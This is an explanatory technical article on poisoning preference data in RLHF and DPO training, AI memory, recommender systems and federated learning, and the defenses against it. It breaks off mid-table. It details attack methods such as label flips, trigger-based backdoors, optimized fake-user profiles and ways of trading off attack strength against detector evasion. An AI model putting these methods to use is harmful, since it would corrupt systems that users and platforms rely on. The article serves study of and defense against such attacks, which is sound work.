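# Poisoned user feedback: attacks on personalized and shared preference models, and the defenses that carry over

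## How systems learn preferences, and where an attacker can reach them

Preference poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a computer system uses to learn what people want. Those data can be star ratings in an online shop, thumbs under a chatbot's answer, or a note in an assistant's memory that its user is vegetarian. A handful of records can change what everyone else sees. For example, visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer, and a leaderboard ranks the models by those votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two of 57,477 older votes from the site put a different model in first place. Nothing suggests that either voter was cheating, but an attacker would cast such votes on purpose.

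A preference signal is any data that a system treats as evidence of what a user wants, such as a rating, a vote, a choice between two answers, an accepted edit, or a stored note. Poisoning means supplying crafted training data or stored data so that the system later behaves as the attacker wishes. A backdoor is poisoned behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare word. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the system behaves normally without the trigger.

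### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each contestant has a score $r$, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance is 50% with a score gap of 0, 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding ten points to everybody's score doesn't change these chances.

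The site estimates the scores by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable, so upsets affect them most. Suppose the current scores give A a 95% chance against B. A win for A differs from the prediction by only 0.05 and barely moves the scores, while a win for B differs by 0.95 and moves them much more. The two votes that Huang and colleagues removed were upsets of this kind, in which a GPT-4 model near the top lost to the models in 43rd and 45th place. Without those losses, it overtook the model just above it.

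### Reward models and RLHF

A leaderboard needs one score per contestant. A chat assistant needs a score for any answer to any prompt, including answers that nobody has ever compared. Developers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r_\phi(x,y)$. Each training record holds a prompt, the answer that won ($y_w$) and the answer that lost ($y_l$), and training adjusts the network to make the following loss small on average:

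$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

This is Bradley-Terry again, with a network in place of the list of scores. If the network scores the winner one point above the loser, the record contributes 0.31 to the loss. Swapping the winner and the loser in the record, known as a label flip, raises that contribution to 1.31 and makes training push the two scores in the opposite direction. The flip requires no change to the prompt or either answer.

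Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to steer an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them, with about 13,000 training prompts.
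2. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers each. One ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, and these trained the reward model.
3. The assistant answered prompts from a further dataset of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) made high-scoring answers more likely.

Written out, the third step maximizes

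$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the assistant in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood after the first step, and the KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart in the probabilities they give to answers. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because an assistant that chases the reward model's score too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. It also puts a rough limit on the damage from a reward model that somebody has corrupted.

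The recipe gives a few people a lot of influence. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, so each supplied roughly a fortieth of the judgments that shaped every answer. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. The prompts came largely from a different group, customers trying out earlier models, and OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user ID. The text and the judgment in a single training record can therefore come from different sources, and an attacker may control only one.

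### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best policy (the rule that gives each answer its probability) is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

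Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a ratio of probabilities. Write $\rho_w$ for the probability that the assistant in training gives to the winning answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it, and $\rho_l$ for the same ratio for the losing answer. Putting these into the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

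$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w - \beta\log\rho_l\big)\big]$$

The assistant's own probabilities now replace the reward model. Each training step makes the winning answer more likely and the losing answer less likely, with a weight that grows the more the assistant's current ordering contradicts the label, so a false label gets a large weight. If the assistant already gives 90% probability to the honest verdict on some pair, the honest record has a weight of only 0.1, while the flipped record has a weight of 0.9 in the opposite direction. Flipping the label removes the first effect and adds the second, and the two weights sum to one at any point in training.

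*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a simplified class of models in which a flipped label has the same effect on every DPO training step. Anyone who has the data and the model's features can calculate that effect beforehand, which helps an attacker choose which labels to flip and a defender identify the dangerous pairs. DPO also removes a chance to catch false comparisons. Under RLHF, comparisons are used to train a reward model, which the developer can test on its own before using it, while DPO trains the assistant on them directly.

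### Shared parts and personal parts

In their standard form, both methods learn one set of preferences for everyone. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that the result suits an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training on the pooled votes favors directness and serves the 40% badly. Developers who want to avoid this have to keep some preferences separate, and where they keep them determines which users are harmed by bad data.

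The shared weights are the parameters that serve all users, including those of a shared reward model. Corrupting them can affect every user, even people who have never rated anything. Removing the corruption generally requires retraining.

A per-user vector or adapter is a small block of numbers that belongs to one person. The vector may be an extra input to a common model. An adapter is a modest set of additional parameters that the system loads for that user only. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, offer an especially clean version, in which the reward for user $i$ is a weighted mix of $K$ common scoring functions:

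$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

All users share the functions $\phi_k$, but each user $i$ has their own weights $w_{i,k}$. Corrupting one user's weights harms that user, while corrupting a function harms all users in proportion to the weight they put on it. An attacker can therefore harm a particular group. For example, corrupting the function that represents a taste for medical detail would mostly harm the people who have that taste.

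Storing a preference as a text memory doesn't change any model parameters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) documents a setup in which the assistant receives a list of written memories about the user along with its instructions. Under one version of those instructions, it may leave out a memory only if the memory is completely unrelated and would mislead. A false memory in such a list affects one person, but it can affect many of that person's conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep from information that ChatGPT draws from past chats. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also curated memories from the chat history in the background, so a preference can be stored without anyone asking for it.

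Feedback used to personalize a model for one user can also affect the model everyone shares. In the method of Cai and colleagues, each user's few comparisons first set that user's weights, and then a second round of training uses the results from many users to update the shared functions and the starting weights for new users. The second round gives extra emphasis to users whose preferences are hard to learn. This is a sensible way to avoid neglecting minorities, but it would also emphasize a fake user with deliberately strange preferences. Under OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the company may also use memories to improve its models for everyone unless the user turns this off, and deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it.

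### The threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Attackers here target one user, a group of users, or everyone. They usually want to promote or demote something, such as a product, an opinion or a kind of answer, though some only want to make the system worse.

What the attacker can touch varies more:

| Attacker controls | In practice | Reaches first |
|---|---|---|
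| Labels | An annotator or voter picks the worse answer on purpose | The shared reward model or, under DPO, the assistant itself |
| Prompts | A customer or annotator writes text on which people then pass judgment | The same places, with room to plant a trigger |
| Accounts | One person runs many fake users, also known as sybils | Any system that counts each account as an independent person |
| Model updates | In federated learning, where devices train locally and send in parameter changes instead of raw data, one device sends a crafted change | The shared weights |
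| Documents | A file or web page that the assistant reads contains text aimed at its memory | One user's text memory |

In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker controls some of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the parameters. The fourth row is model poisoning. NIST also notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require someone to act both during training, to plant the trigger, and during use, to put it into an input. The person who enters the trigger can be an innocent user if it is a word that people type anyway.

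NIST uses three terms for how much an attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, separate knowledge of the data from knowledge of the model, since an attacker might have one without the other. White-box results are useful even if no real attacker knows that much, because they show the worst case.

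Every attacker also has a limited budget. Fake accounts take money and effort, annotators must be paid, and malware reaches a limited number of devices. Researchers report the budget either as a poisoning rate, the share of the data that is poisoned, or as a poison count, the number of poisoned examples. The difference matters when datasets grow. An attack that must poison 1% of the data needs ten times as many poisoned examples if the dataset is ten times larger, but the extra data give no protection if 250 examples are enough at any dataset size. Researchers usually measure the outcome by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the poisoned system does what the attacker wanted.

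### An unusual preference is not an error

Poisoned preference data is harder to detect than poisoned image labels. If an attacker labels stop signs as speed limit signs, anyone who looks at the pictures can find the bad labels, but there is no similar way to check a vote for the shorter of two poems. Wu and colleagues conclude that even screening by hand cannot reliably identify poisoned comparisons, because each one may reflect somebody's odd taste.

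Honest raters often disagree, so an attacker's flipped votes can blend in with theirs. The contractors who trained InstructGPT had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, yet they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Even when people share the same scores for two answers, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 27% of honest votes will go to the lower-scoring answer if the scores differ by 1.

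A defender can learn more from patterns across many votes than from any single vote. Careless mistakes scatter and partly cancel, whereas an attacker picks flips that all push the same way. Yang and colleagues stress that most earlier work on robust preference training dealt with random noise or shifts in the data, not with an adversary who chooses which votes to flip. But a sincere minority's votes also push in a consistent direction. Gârbacea cites evidence that disagreement between annotators reflects real diversity of preference, and that models predict minority annotators badly even when they predict the majority well. A filter that uses only the votes can fail to distinguish the 40% who want caveats from a campaign to fill every answer with caveats, so a rule that discards outliers will discard some of both.

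Huang and colleagues had a strong AI model review the two comparisons that decide first place in a 57,477-vote Arena ranking, and it judged both to be atypical of what users prefer. Deleting them changes the winner, but keeping them lets two people with unusual taste decide it, and there is no way to tell from the votes alone which choice is right.

Defenders can also check provenance, a record of which person or channel a signal came from. With it, a developer can see whether one account sent five hundred ratings, or whether fifty accounts opened on the same day, without deciding whose taste is legitimate. Provenance is also in tension with privacy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stores the entire conversation behind a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for up to five years, and it separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. Any check that relies on linking ratings from the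 same account has to run before that separation.

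## Fake users in recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which products, films or posts to show each person, usually by learning from what other people bought, watched or rated. This gives sellers a motive to invent customers. In a practice researchers call shilling, an attacker opens fake accounts, gives each one a plausible history, and uses them all to promote or demote one item. Researchers have studied shilling for more than twenty years, far longer than they have studied chatbot feedback.

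### How one person's ratings change another's recommendations

Collaborative filtering starts from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty because each user rates only a small fraction of a large catalog, so the system predicts the missing ratings. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two classic methods. A user-based method finds people whose ratings resemble yours and suggests what they liked. An item-based method suggests items whose ratings resemble those of items you liked. Under the user-based method, an attacker who copies your ratings is counted among the people similar to you and can influence what the system recommends to you.

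Matrix factorization does the same job with vectors. Each user $u$ gets a short list of numbers $\mathbf{p}_u$, each item $i$ gets a list $\mathbf{q}_i$ of the same length, and the predicted rating is their product:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mathbf{p}_u \cdot \mathbf{q}_i$$

Training adjusts the user and item vectors until the predictions match the known ratings. All users share the item vectors, so a stranger's rating can affect your recommendations.

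In a made-up example with two numbers per vector, Ana's vector is (2, 0), Ben's is (0, 2), and a garden hose's is (0.5, 1). The system predicts that Ana will rate the hose 1 and Ben will rate it 2. A fake account copies Ana's ratings, so that training gives it her vector, and then rates the hose 5. The system had predicted 1 for that account, so the error is 4. A training step with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.1 × 4 × (2, 0) to the hose's vector, which becomes (1.3, 1). Ana's predicted rating rises from 1 to 2.6 although she did nothing, while Ben's stays at 2. The fake account's other ratings, known as filler ratings, therefore determine which users the attack affects.

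Many sites have few star ratings and learn from clicks and purchases instead. A common training rule for such data, Bayesian personalized ranking, pairs an item $i$ that user $u$ chose with an item $j$ that the user never touched, and minimizes $-\log\sigma(\hat y_{ui}-\hat y_{uj})$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted score. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the chosen item as the winner, even though nobody compared the two items. One click from a fake account can therefore count as a win for the promoted item over any other item the account never touched.

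### From hand-made profiles to optimized ones

The early attacks were recipes that anyone could follow:

| Attack | Filler items | Filler ratings | Rating for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picked at random | Near the site's overall average | Highest, to promote it |
| Average | Picked at random | Near each item's own average | Highest, to promote it |
| Bandwagon | Include very popular items | Ordinary or high | Highest, to promote it |
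| Love/hate | Picked at random | Highest | Lowest, to demote it |

The average attack blends in better than the random attack, but the attacker has to know the average rating of every filler item. The bandwagon attack needs only a list of bestsellers, and it makes the fake accounts similar to many real users. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, that attacks following a fixed procedure also produce a predictable pattern, which defenders can filter out once they identify it.

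Later attackers optimized the fake ratings. The attacker picks some ratings, trains a copy of the recommender on the real and fake data together, checks how far the target item rose, and adjusts the ratings. This is a bilevel problem because one optimization (training the recommender) sits inside another (improving the attack). Solving it directly would require retraining the whole model after every small change to the ratings, so most of the new ideas in this literature are shortcuts.

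### The 2021 attack on a deep-learning recommender

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) found such a shortcut for recommenders that use neural networks in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*. They attacked NeuMF, which combines the vector product above with a layered network that can pick up less regular links between users and items.

The attacker may add at most $m$ fake users, each of whom rates the target item $t$ and up to $n$ fillers. The aim is to maximize the target's hit ratio, the share of real users who find it among their top $K$ recommendations:

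$$\max\ \mathrm{HR}_t@K \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \mathbf{y}_v\rVert_0 \le n+1 \ \text{ for each of the } m \text{ fake users}$$

Here, $\mathbf{y}_v$ is the fake user's row in the table, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts its filled cells. In most experiments, $n$ was 30 and $K$ was 10.

A hit ratio moves in jumps, since an item is either on a list or off it, and training needs something smoother. Huang, Mu and colleagues replaced it with a loss for each real user:

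$$l_u = \max\Big\{\min_{i\in L_u}\log \hat y_{ui} - \log \hat y_{ut},\ -\kappa\Big\}$$

$L_u$ is the user's current recommendation list. The loss measures how far the target item falls short of the last item on that list. Once the target exceeds that item by a margin $\kappa$, further gains no longer reduce the loss, so the attack stops promoting the target to users who already see it.

Next, the attacker trains a private copy of the recommender with its normal loss plus the attack loss, which yields a model of the system as it would look after a successful attack. The attacker then adds a fake user to that model and uses the 30 items it predicts the user would like best as the fillers. Each time the method picks an item as a filler, it multiplies that item's chance of being picked again by a factor below 1 (0.9 on one dataset, 0.3 on another), so the fake accounts don't all rate the same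 films. Finally, it draws each filler's rating from a bell curve fitted to real ratings, so the scores look ordinary.

The experiments used two sets of MovieLens film ratings and one dataset from the music site Last.fm that records which artists each user tagged. The table gives the results for unpopular target items when the number of fake users the attacker adds is 5% of the number of real users.

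| Dataset | Real users | Fake users | Hit ratio before | Best older attack | New attack | Real users reached, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 47 | 0% | 0.33% | 2.06% | 19 |
| Last.fm | 701 | 35 | 0.03% | 1.18% | 1.61% | 11 |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 302 | 0% | 0.34% | 0.60% | 36 |

Huang, Mu and colleagues describe the Last.fm attack as reaching about 52.6 times more users, which is true, but the multiple is large in good part because very few users saw the item before the attack. In all three datasets, the attacker used more fake accounts than there were real people who saw the item after the attack.

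The attack lost little effectiveness when the attacker knew less. When the attacker had only 30% of the MovieLens-1M ratings, the hit ratio for randomly chosen targets was 0.92%, compared with 0.99% with all of them. On MovieLens-100K, the hit ratio barely changed when the victim's network had a different number of layers from the attacker's copy. Many sites publish their users' ratings, so an attacker could collect enough data with a web crawler.

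### A training method that helped attackers

In *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied contrastive learning, which people had adopted partly because it made recommenders more robust. Contrastive learning adds a second task to training. The system makes two slightly altered versions of each user's or item's vector, pulls them together, and pushes different users and items apart. This keeps overall accuracy steady when the data are noisy.

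Contrastive learning also makes individual items easier to promote. Under Bayesian personalized ranking alone, popular items are often the preferred item in training comparisons, so training pulls them and the users into tight clusters. Unpopular items are mostly the less preferred ones, so they drift away from all users. The repulsion in contrastive learning breaks up the clusters and spreads users and items more evenly, which leaves an obscure item closer to more users. This helps people find good films that are little known, but it also helps sellers promote bad products, because the items attackers want to promote are usually unpopular.

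Wang, Yin and colleagues limited the attacker to fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, each no more active than the average real user. On data from the review site Epinions, a simple random attack put the target item in the top 50 for 0.42% of users of LightGCN, a standard recommender without contrastive training, and for 1.61% of users of XSimGCL, which uses contrastive training. The team's own attack, CLeaR, promotes the target directly and also increases the spread of the learned representations. It reached 0.95% of users on LightGCN, 4.70% on XSimGCL and 5.56% on SSL4Rec, another contrastive system. On SSL4Rec, increasing the spread alone reached 1.58%, and direct promotion alone reached 3.59%.

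The results vary a great deal between datasets, and the best result on Yelp data was below 0.03%. These are also white-box figures, though a version that attacked a substitute model was only slightly less effective. On data from Douban, a Chinese review site, the hit ratio on SSL4Rec fell from 1.81% to 1.71%. The usual measure of robustness didn't capture these effects, because overall accuracy barely changes when one item out of thousands ranks higher than it should.

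### Smaller budgets and language models

Most of this work assumed that the attacker could supply at least 1% of a site's users, which means 10,000 accounts on a site with a million. Mao and colleagues reduced this to between 0.05% and 0.1% by promoting a second item along with the target, the item the attacker wants recommended. Their method looks for a "trigger item" that is easy to recommend to the intended audience and has the fake users choose both items. The recommender learns to associate the two, so promoting the trigger item also moves the target up in the recommendations.

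On Amazon book data, five fake accounts raised the target's hit ratio in a group of similar readers from 0 to 0.38%, and ten raised it to 1.14%. A comparable older attack scored zero with either number of accounts. The published percentages are all consistent with a group of about 1,050 readers, which would mean that five accounts got the target recommended to 4 people and ten got it recommended to 12. Mao and colleagues caution that the results come from public research datasets and don't show what would happen on a large commercial platform. It remains unclear whether attacking a site with 100 million users would take a handful of fake accounts or 0.05% of the user base, which would be 50,000 accounts.

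Attacks on recommenders built on language models have produced much larger numbers. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacked a generative recommender built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. A generative recommender represents each item as a short code and generates the code of the next item much as a chatbot generates the next word. The attacker could add fake purchase histories and query the finished recommender, but could not edit product descriptions or see inside the model.

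Each fake history consists of one or two ordinary items, then a bestseller that serves as the trigger, then the obscure product the attacker wants to sell. The attacker queries the recommender to find opening items that it recommends often and after which it already tends to suggest the bestseller. This makes the fake history follow a path that many real customers take.

When poisoned histories made up 1% of the training data, the share of test cases with the target item in the top ten rose by 52.4 percentage points on Amazon industrial products, 33.9 on office products and 23.0 on short videos. At 0.5%, the gains were 36.7, 21.5 and 23.2 points. In one example, a metal clamp moved from outside the top 50 to first place for a customer whose latest item was a digital caliper. Recommendation accuracy for customers without a trigger stayed about the same, apart from a small drop on the video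 data.

This is the strongest recent result for an attacker who controls only fake histories, but it isn't comparable with the hit ratios above. Every test case ended with the trigger, so the 52.4 points apply to people who have just picked that bestseller, while the other studies counted a much broader set of users. At the larger budget, most of the gain came from simply pairing the two products. Random openings followed by the trigger gained 43.3 points on industrial products, and random histories without the trigger gained 0.1. Choosing the openings carefully mattered more at 0.5%, where it beat random openings by 36.7 to 19.9.

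An attacker who can also edit product text is even more effective. In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) added a trigger to some product titles and had fake users pick those products. With 1% of the data poisoned, a recommender that reads titles chose the item with the trigger in 96% to 100% of tests, regardless of the customer's tastes. This access is realistic because sellers write their own titles on many marketplaces. Defenders can also inspect the titles, and Ning and colleagues trained a language model to spot those with out-of-place text.

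Language models can also operate the fake accounts. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent runs each account and a coordinator directs the group. Some agents test what the site accepts, some build up an innocent history, some promote the target, and some stay idle. The coordinator watches the recommendations its accounts receive and slows the campaign when the site seems to be discounting their activity. Nguyen and colleagues report that the attack beat earlier ones that used the same number of accounts, and that it needed no training beforehand.

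### How detectors work, and what it costs to evade them

A defender can filter out suspicious accounts before training or change the training so that bad data do less harm. Robust aggregation, which limits the pull of extreme contributions, belongs to the second kind. Most fake-profile detectors are filters, and the older ones compute statistics from each user's ratings. A typical example is rating deviation from mean agreement:

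$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i\in I_u}\frac{|y_{ui}-\bar y_i|}{c_i}$$

$I_u$ is the set of items the user rated, $\bar y_i$ is an item's average rating, and $c_i$ is its number of ratings. Giving 5 stars to a film that averages 3 adds 0.5 to the sum if four people have rated it, but only 0.005 if four hundred have. The statistic therefore gives the most weight to strong opinions about obscure items, which both shills and devoted fans of obscure films have.

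Huang, Mu and colleagues tested their attack against a detector with two stages. The first is a classifier that uses five such statistics to pick out suspicious users. The second counts how many suspects gave each item the top rating, treats any item above a threshold as a likely target, and removes only the suspects who gave a likely target the top rating. Against the older attacks, the detector missed at most 6% of the fake users and removed hardly any real ones.

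Against the new attack, the detector caught about 36 of the 47 fake users but also removed roughly 120 of the 943 real ones. Removing these users still lowered the hit ratio for randomly chosen targets from 1.51% to 0.67%, compared with 0.25% before any attack. With a fifth as many fake users, the new attack did no better than the old ones. The detector also had a large advantage, since Huang, Mu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each attack on 300 labeled examples of its fake users, which a real defender would rarely have.

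Evading detection also weakens the attack. Fake users are easiest to catch through the item they have in common, so an attacker can stop requiring every account to rate it. When Huang, Mu and colleagues did this, the hit ratio fell from 1.51% to 0.64%. Mao and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with a detector that scores each user by how often the items in their history occur together elsewhere. They report the detector's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random fake user looks more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When every fake account held both the trigger and the target, the AUC was 0.72 and the hit ratio was 0.74%. When only 30% of them did, the AUC fell to 0.61 and the hit ratio to 0.40%.

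Newer attacks try to avoid this trade-off. In *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, Qiao, Chen and Yuan (2025) argue that earlier methods rarely combined strong promotion with realistic behavior. Their attack generates fake users with a diffusion model, the type of model used in many image generators, and pushes the profiles to differ from one another.

Some claims of stealth are weaker than they look. Mao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested their attacks on a 2015 detector that spreads suspicion through the network of users and items. When set to flag 1% of real users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of Zhang and colleagues' fake users, about as many as random flagging would. In Mao and colleagues' tests, its area under the curve never exceeded 0.22, far below the 0.5 expected from random ranking. The detector consistently ranked fake users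 as less suspicious than real ones, so a defender who noticed could reverse the ranking and get at least 0.78.

Detectors have also begun to use language models. *SemanticShield* (2025) first narrows down the suspected users, then uses a fine-tuned language model to audit their histories, taking into account what the items are. A history of unrelated products might pass a purely numerical check but look odd to a reader, although genuine users buy unrelated products too.

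### Fixed items and open-ended answers

These detectors depend on a fixed catalog. MovieLens-1M has about 270 ratings per film, enough to establish a film's normal rating and notice a sudden run of top marks. A chatbot writes a new answer almost every time, and often only one person judges it, so a detector has no average to compare that rating with and no run of top marks to count. A defender could group answers by some feature, such as length or the mention of a brand, but would have to guess which feature the attacker cares about.

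A shill in a recommender system can promote only items already in the catalog, and the site can check whether a particular item has started to appear on too many lists. Someone who poisons chatbot feedback can promote a way of answering, such as flattery or a political slant. The reward model applies what it learned from that feedback to prompts nobody has rated, so the effect can appear in conversations with no obvious connection to the poisoned votes.

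## Malicious clients in personalized federated learning

In federated learning, the server receives only parameter changes from people's devices, known as clients, and never sees the data behind them. Phone keyboards learn to predict words this way. This protects privacy, but the server can't inspect the training data as a shopping site can inspect the ratings it trains on, and a dishonest client can send any parameter change.

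### Federated averaging

The standard method, federated averaging, repeats the same round many times:

1. The server picks some clients and sends them the current shared parameters $\theta$.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data. Client $j$ has $n_j$ examples.
3. Each client sends back its update $\Delta_j$, the difference between its trained parameters and $\theta$.
4. The server adds a weighted average of the updates to the shared parameters:

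$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_j \frac{n_j}{\sum_k n_k}\,\Delta_j$$

If five clients have equal amounts of data, each update gets a weight of one fifth. In a scaling attack, a malicious client multiplies its update by five to cancel this weighting.

A single shared model works poorly when clients' data differ a lot, so personalized federated learning gives each client its own version.

Some methods keep part of the network local. An image classifier has an encoder $f_\omega$, which turns a picture into a list of features, and a final classifier $h$, which turns those features into a label. Client $i$ computes

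$$\hat y = h_{\psi_i}\big(f_\omega(x)\big)$$

All clients train the encoder parameters $\omega$ together, but each client keeps its classifier parameters $\psi_i$ local, as in FedPer and FedRep. FedBN instead shares everything except the batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers.

The alternative is local fine-tuning. The clients share the entire model, and after the shared training, each one trains its copy a little further on its own data.

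### Why personalization seemed to block backdoors

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, ran 600 experiments to test whether either approach stops a backdoor from spreading between clients. They used handwritten characters split among 200 clients and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, split among 100. One malicious client took part in every tenth round. For most triggers, it altered half of its images and gave them the label the attacker wanted, so 0.55% of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned.

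That was enough to defeat ordinary federated averaging. A trigger that faintly overlaid a cartoon on each photograph succeeded 97.5% of the time on ResNet-18, the larger of the two networks tested. FedRep kept this attack's success rate below 20% and the others' below 10%. Local fine-tuning gave no protection, even after 50 passes over each client's clean data.

The difference came from the classifiers. When Qin and colleagues plotted the features from FedRep's shared encoder, most of the images with the trigger formed one cluster, which showed that the encoder had learned to recognize the trigger. But the honest clients had trained their classifiers only on clean images, so those classifiers had never learned to connect the cluster with the attacker's label. A client that fine-tunes a shared model starts with that connection already learned.

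Another experiment supports this explanation. Retraining only the classifier of a poisoned ResNet-18 left the attack's success rate at 97.4%. Simple-Tuning, a defense that resets the classifier to random values before retraining it, lowered the rate to 47.2%. On a smaller network, it lowered the rate from 76.7% to 13.8%.

In these results, FedBN's protection on ResNet-18 disappeared when every client had the same mix of images. Keeping layers private helped only because the clients' private layers had grown different from one another, and an attacker might find a way around those differences.

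### BapFL

*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor attack that works when clients share only their encoders and keep their classifiers private. A normal backdoor attack changes the attacker's encoder and classifier together, so honest clients receive only half of it. BapFL instead makes the encoder represent an image with the trigger as if it were an ordinary image of the target class. Any classifier that recognizes the target class will then assign the triggered image to that class, even if it was never trained on a poisoned one.

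In each training step, the malicious client does the following:

1. It trains its encoder and classifier normally on clean images, so its classifier stays similar to everyone else's.
2. It adds random noise to the classifier, to imitate the variety among other clients' classifiers.
3. It freezes the classifier and adjusts only the encoder, until the noisy classifier assigns images with the trigger to the target class.

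Because the noise changes at every step, the encoder has to learn features that many slightly different classifiers misclassify. The attacker needs no information about the other clients. Ye and colleagues tested the attack against FedPer with 50 clients, two of them malicious, on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Scaling attack | BapFL without noise | Full BapFL |
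|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 37% | 78.46% | 94.21% |
| Fashion-MNIST | about 38% | 71.52% | 80.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 23% | 49.3% | 58.89% |

Most of the gain over the scaling attack came from leaving the classifier unchanged, and the noise added another 9 to 16 points. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

Two of the 50 clients were malicious. Only five clients took part in each round, and both malicious ones joined every round once the attack began, so the attacker supplied two fifths of the updates. With one malicious client supplying one fifth of the updates, BapFL still reached 89.67% on MNIST and 53.52% on CIFAR-10. If the server picked clients at random from a large population, the attacker would take part in far fewer rounds. When Ye and colleagues let the malicious clients attack only every sixteenth round, BapFL became much weaker, although combining it with scaling brought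 it back up to 83.64% on MNIST.

Differences between clients still offered some protection. With the most uneven split of the data, where many clients had few or no images of most classes, the attack's success rate fell to 46.82% on MNIST and 18.25% on CIFAR-10.

### Four ways to limit a bad update

A server can compare its clients' updates even though it can't inspect their data. If five clients propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5 to the same parameter, the plain average is 1.16, and the last client accounts for 1.0 of that.

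Norm clipping limits the size of each update. If an update's length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ exceeds a limit $H$, the server multiplies it by $H/\lVert\Delta\rVert$. With a limit of 0.5, the 5 in the example becomes 0.5 and the average falls to 0.26. Taking the median of each parameter separately gives 0.2. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.23.

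Multi-Krum scores whole updates rather than individual parameters. For each update, the server adds up the distances to its nearest neighbors among the other updates. It then averages only the updates with the lowest totals. The original version, Krum, keeps only the update with the lowest total.

Ye and colleagues tried all four against BapFL on MNIST:

| Defense | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
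|---|---|---|
| None | 94.21% | 98.62% |
| Norm clipping, loose limit (0.5) | 88.52% | 97.95% |
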